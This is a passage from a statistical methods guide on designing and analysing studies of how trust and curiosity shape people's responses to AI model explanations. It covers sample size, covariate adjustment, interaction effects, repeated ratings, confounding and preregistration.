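| 0.5 | 0.75 | 95 |
| 0.7 | 0.51 | 64 |

The tax study found a correlation of about 0.7 using trust scores that people gave after reading the explanation. Trust measured before the explanation will probably have a correlation closer to 0.3, and adjusting for it would reduce the required sample by 11 people. Adjusting for curiosity, which had a correlation of 0.15 in the tax study, would reduce the sample by about three.

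An earlier measurement of the outcome is often a better covariate than a trust or curiosity score, and Borm and colleagues derived their formula for this case. In a refund study, every participant could first rate one of the chatbot's other replies, and the researchers could adjust for that rating.

Researchers who recruit all 126 people gain power instead. According to *A Rule of Thumb for the Power Gain due to Covariate Adjustment* (2023), adjustment multiplies a power of 80% by about 1 + r²/2. With a correlation r of 0.3, power rises to about 84%. The rule overestimates power when the correlation is strong. At 0.7, it gives almost 100%, while a direct calculation gives about 97.5%.

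Covariate adjustment is an established method in clinical trials, and several regulatory agencies have published guidance on it (Kanata, Hagiwara and Oba, 2025, *Blinded sample size recalculation in randomized controlled trials with analysis of covariance*). The main danger is that researchers may try several sets of covariates and keep the one that gives the result they like, so Borm and colleagues advise naming the covariates in advance.

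### Testing whether trust changes the effect

The business-process and tax studies adjusted for trust in a way that assumes better explanations help everyone equally. To test this assumption, researchers add an interaction term:

rating = b₀ + b₁ × explanation + b₂ × trust + b₃ × (explanation × trust) + leftover variation

Here "explanation" is 1 for people who saw one and 0 for everyone else, and "trust" is the number of points by which a person's trust is above or below the average. Suppose the estimates are b₀ = 4.0, b₁ = 0.6, b₂ = 0.5 and b₃ = 0.3 (the numbers are invented):

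- A reader with average trust rates the reply 4.0 without an explanation (b₀).
- An explanation raises that reader's rating by 0.6 (b₁).
- Among people who see no explanation, each extra point of trust goes with a rating 0.5 higher (b₂).
- With each extra point of trust, the explanation adds 0.3 more (b₃).

| Reader | Rating without explanation | Rating with explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
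| Wary (2 points below average) | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Average | 4.0 | 4.6 | 0.6 |
| Trusting (2 points above average) | 5.0 | 6.2 | 1.2 |

The meaning of b₁ depends on whether trust is measured from its average. If the researchers enter the raw scores, from 1 to 7 with an average of 4, the same data give b₁ = 0.6 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.6. This is the predicted effect on a reader whose trust is 0, a score nobody can have. Anyone who mistook it for the average effect would wrongly report that explanations lower ratings.

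Even a clear interaction wouldn't show that trust causes the difference. The researchers randomised the explanation but not people's trust, and trusting readers may also be younger or more used to chatbots. The interaction would be enough for a tax authority that wants to know who benefits from explanations, but it wouldn't show that making wary readers more trusting would help them benefit too.

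### Why interactions take so many people

*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a post by the statistician Andrew Gelman, explains the problem with a simple design. Half of the participants are in each of two categories, here wary and trusting, and half of each category get the treatment. If σ is the standard deviation of the ratings and N is the number of people, the standard errors are:

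- main effect (the average effect on all readers): 2σ/√N
- interaction (the difference between the effects on the two kinds of reader): 4σ/√N

The standard error of an interaction is twice that of a main effect because the interaction is the difference between two effects, each estimated from half of the people, and subtracting one from the other combines their errors. A study therefore needs four times as many people to estimate an interaction as precisely as a main effect. If the interaction is also half the size of the main effect, the study needs 4 × 4 = 16 times as many people for the same power.

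In the refund study, 126 people are enough to detect an average gain of 0.6. The number needed for the interaction depends on how the gain differs between readers:

| Gain for wary readers | Gain for trusting readers | Interaction | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.3 | about 2,000 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | about 500 |
| 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | about 126 |

The last row resembles the business-process researchers' suggestion that the gain may vanish for readers with little trust. A study of a few hundred people could test for a pattern that extreme, but it would probably miss the milder one in the first row.

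If the first row were true and only 126 people took part, the chance of finding a significant interaction would be about 10%. Only large overestimates would reach significance, so significant estimates would average about 1.0 instead of the true 0.3.

Some guides state the same rule in different terms. *Interaction analyses* (2019), for example, recommends four times the sample for an interaction half as large as the main effect, and 16 times for one a quarter as large. It measures both effects as correlations, and on that scale an interaction half as large as the main effect corresponds to the middle row of the table, where the two kinds of reader differ by as much as the average gain.

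Many published studies are too small to reliably detect the interactions they test. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* examined 159 studies from influential psychology journals and found a median power of 18% for interactions of a typical size. In its simulations with the same number of participants, committing in advance to the direction of the interaction raised power by 21%, and using a mixed design, in which each person experiences both versions of one factor, raised it by 75%. A refund study could use a mixed design by showing everyone some replies with explanations and some without.

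### Several ratings from one person

Two ratings from the same person tell researchers less about differences between people than two ratings from different people. In the tax study, 128 people gave 256 ratings, which the analysis treated as independent. If each person gives m ratings, and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, then for a question about people, such as whether trusting readers give higher ratings:

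effective number of ratings = total ratings / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If each person's ratings had a correlation of 0.5, the 256 ratings would be worth only about 171 independent ones, and the analysis would have overstated the certainty of the link with trust. The same analysis would understate the certainty of a comparison between two language models rated by the same people, because a generous person rates both models higher, and subtracting one rating from the other removes that effect.

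Mixed-effects models handle both situations. They give every person an offset for being generally generous or harsh, and they can do the same for every refund case, since some are easier to explain:

rating = average + effect × explanation + person's offset + case's offset + leftover variation

Kim and colleagues used a model of this kind, with an offset for each of their 308 participants and each question. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a similar task, but its model also let the effect of a contradiction in a reply vary by person and by topic.

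A study that tests trust as a moderator needs a model that lets the effect of explanations vary among people with the same level of trust, because people respond differently to explanations for many reasons besides trust. Without that variation, the model treats those other differences as noise that more ratings per person can average out, and its estimate of trust's moderating effect will look more precise than it is.

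Comparing each person with themselves also requires fewer participants. If people's ratings with and without an explanation have a correlation of 0.5, a study needs about 34 people instead of 126 to detect the gain of 0.6. Lasting differences between people in trust, curiosity or generosity can't distort the comparison, because everyone is in both conditions.

With this design, a bare answer may look worse to someone who has just read a full explanation, so researchers should randomise the order and check whether it affects the results. The design also doesn't cancel out changes in trust during the session. For example, if an explanation shows that the chatbot misread a date, the reader may trust the next reply less.

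### When people choose whether to read

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people answered 60.1% of questions correctly when they clicked on a source and 49.2% when they were offered sources but didn't click. The sources were mostly accurate, so reading them probably helped. But people who click may also be more careful, and might have done better anyway. Everyone also answered four questions without sources, so the researchers could check whether frequent clickers did better on those too.

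In randomised studies, people also choose whether to read the explanations they are assigned. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that its experiments rested on an unstated assumption that participants would look at all explanations with equal care. It suggests that people may look more closely when the AI contradicts their first choice. If researchers compare only the careful readers with people who got no explanation, they lose the benefit of random assignment. They should compare everyone they offered an explanation with everyone they didn't. This measures the effect of offering one, which is what the tax authority can control.

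Without random assignment, adjustment has to remove bias, which is much harder than adding precision. Researchers would need to accurately measure everything that affects both whether people read the explanation and how well they do.

*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates the second requirement with simulated data on ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools over 120 summer days. Both rose in hot weather, so they correlated at 0.49. Adjusting for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02. Adjusting instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, reduced it only to 0.33. In 10,000 repetitions of the simulation, the link between ice cream and deaths was still significant 92% of the time after adjusting for these ratings.

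The same can happen with curiosity. Suppose it has a correlation of 0.5 with reading the explanation and 0.5 with answering correctly, and the explanation itself does nothing. Reading and answering correctly will then have a correlation of 0.25. How much of it remains after adjustment depends on the questionnaire:

| Reliability of the curiosity score | Correlation left after adjustment |
|---|---|
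| 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.03 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 |
| 0.4 | 0.17 |

More participants make the problem worse, because the bias stays the same size but a larger study is more likely to find it statistically significant. With a reliability of 0.7, a study of 100 people would have about a one in seven chance of finding the useless explanation effective, and a study of 1,000 would have about a four in five chance. Westfall and Yarkoni found the same pattern across many combinations of sample size and reliability.

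A questionnaire that measures the wrong kind of curiosity is worse than one that measures the right kind unreliably. Litman's scale of general curiosity only weakly predicted how curious people were about trivia questions, so adjusting for such a score would leave nearly all of the false correlation.

Random assignment prevents this problem. When trust and curiosity are unrelated to who gets the explanation, a poor questionnaire only makes the adjustment less useful. Researchers who can't randomise can use structural equation models, which estimate an attitude from people's answers to several statements and allow for the error in each answer. With only one statement, researchers can't estimate the error, but they can repeat the analysis for a range of plausible reliabilities and report the reliability at which the result disappears.

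### When trust and ratings come from one questionnaire

The correlation between trust and perceived quality in the tax study may partly reflect participants' habit of giving high ratings whatever the question. If this habit accounts for 30% of the variance in both scores and the remaining parts are unrelated, the two scores will still have a correlation of 0.30. If the remaining parts of the two scores have a correlation of 0.3, the observed correlation will be 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.3 = 0.51.

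The habit of rating generously matters most when the finding is the link between trust and ratings. In a randomised study of explanations, the habit inflates b₂, the coefficient for trust, but it doesn't create a false effect of the explanation because it is equally common in both groups. It can make adjusting for trust more useful, since a trust score that partly reflects generosity also accounts for generous ratings, but researchers shouldn't attribute the whole benefit to trust.

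The estimated interaction between trust and explanations is a little less reliable. Someone who rates everything 6 or 7 has hardly any room to rate a better explanation higher, so explanations may seem to have less effect on trusting readers only because the scale ends at 7.

Asking about trust in an earlier session removes the influence of a passing good mood, but a lasting habit of agreeing with statements will affect both sessions. Researchers can reduce its effect by mixing statements for and against trust, so that agreeing with everything gives a middling score. They can also include statements on an unrelated subject, such as public transport, to see who agrees with everything. Recording whether people accept the model's answer avoids the problem.

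### Changing the attitude instead of measuring it

Researchers can test whether trust itself makes a difference by varying it at random. MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* describes a 2023 experiment in which Pat Pataranutaporn, Ruby Liu and colleagues had 310 people talk to a mental health chatbot for about half an hour. Beforehand, the researchers told a third of them that the chatbot had no motives, a third that it cared about their wellbeing, and a third that it was malicious and would try to deceive them. Half of each group talked to a chatbot based on GPT-3, and the other half to a version of ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s.

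People who were told that the chatbot was caring rated its mental health advice as more effective, even though the statement had nothing to do with how the chatbot worked. The differences between groups were clearer with GPT-3 than with ELIZA. In the "caring" group, 88% believed what they had heard, compared with 79% of the "no motives" group and 44% of the "malicious" group. Researchers should still compare the full groups, not just the people who believed the statements, because those who believed the chatbot was malicious may have been suspicious from the start or had a bad conversation.

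The statements also changed the conversations. People who thought the chatbot was caring wrote more positively, and it replied more positively, so the groups judged different texts. A study of explanations can avoid this by showing everyone the same reply.

Chen, Kim and colleagues showed people short videos that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. In their first experiment, with 470 people, average trust in the models' outputs was 4.77 out of 7 after the tool video and 4.31 after the companion video. In a second experiment, 604 other people answered factual questions with a model's help after watching one of the videos or no video. All four groups agreed with the model about equally often, between 74% and 77% of the time.

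This doesn't show that trust has no effect on reliance. The difference in trust was about 0.4 standard deviations. If trust and reliance have a correlation of 0.25, as Spillner and colleagues found, we would expect a difference in reliance of only about 0.1 standard deviations. A study with about 150 people per group can reliably detect only differences of about 0.3 standard deviations or more.

The machine video seemed to make people more alert to contradictions. Those who watched it agreed with 57% of self-contradictory replies, compared with 62% across all groups, but they agreed with consistent replies at least as often as others did. In the first experiment, trust in the machine-video group fell between that of the tool and companion groups. The video may therefore have worked by telling people how language models produce text, rather than by making them less trusting in general.

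A stronger intervention can change both trust and reliance, but it may also change what people know about the advice. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that exposes a chatbot's manipulative tactics. People's belief in the chatbot's good intentions fell from 5.02 to 3.51, or 0.84 standard deviations, and their stated intention to rely on its advice fell by 0.52. They also rated the advice itself as more biased, which would be a reason to ignore it whoever it came from.

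Jones and colleagues manipulated the adviser's record, which had a large effect on behaviour when people learned the correct answers. With a weaker manipulation, an interaction between trust and explanations would be very hard to detect. In the invented regression, each point of trust changes the gain from an explanation by 0.3. A video that raised trust by half a point would change the gain by 0.15, and detecting that would take about 8,000 people.

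Similar experiments on curiosity about model explanations are hard to find. Researchers could vary people's curiosity beforehand by telling half of them that refunds normally take one month and the other half that they take three. However, someone who expected to wait one month might find a reason for a three-month wait inadequate, however curious she was.

It might be better to tell half of the readers that they will handle a similar case later, since people are more curious about explanations they expect to be useful. The researchers would have to check that this raised curiosity. Even if it did, expecting a second case could also make people read more carefully for reasons other than curiosity.

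### What to preregister and report

Stumpf, Teso and Daly (2025), in *Explainability in Focus*, the report of a seminar on evaluating explainable AI, include a talk in which Nava Tintarev notes how few studies in the field anyone has repeated. Others can repeat and check a study more easily if the researchers preregister it, which means publicly recording their plans before they collect data. For a study of trust, curiosity and model explanations, they should preregister and report:

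- the main comparison and outcome, with ratings, stated trust and behaviour kept separate
- the exact wording and timing of the trust and curiosity questions, and their reliability in this sample
- which covariates they will adjust for, and the results with and without them
- every interaction they will test, the smallest one that would matter, and how many people it would take to detect
- whom they will exclude, preferably using checks that come before the explanation (Jones and colleagues mixed theirs into the questions that people answered before receiving any advice)
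- whether each person sees one condition or several, in what order, and how the model handles repeated ratings
- the estimated effect of the explanation on its own, with its confidence interval, and not only a test of the whole model
- the full text of every explanation, including wrong ones, and the version of the language model that wrote it
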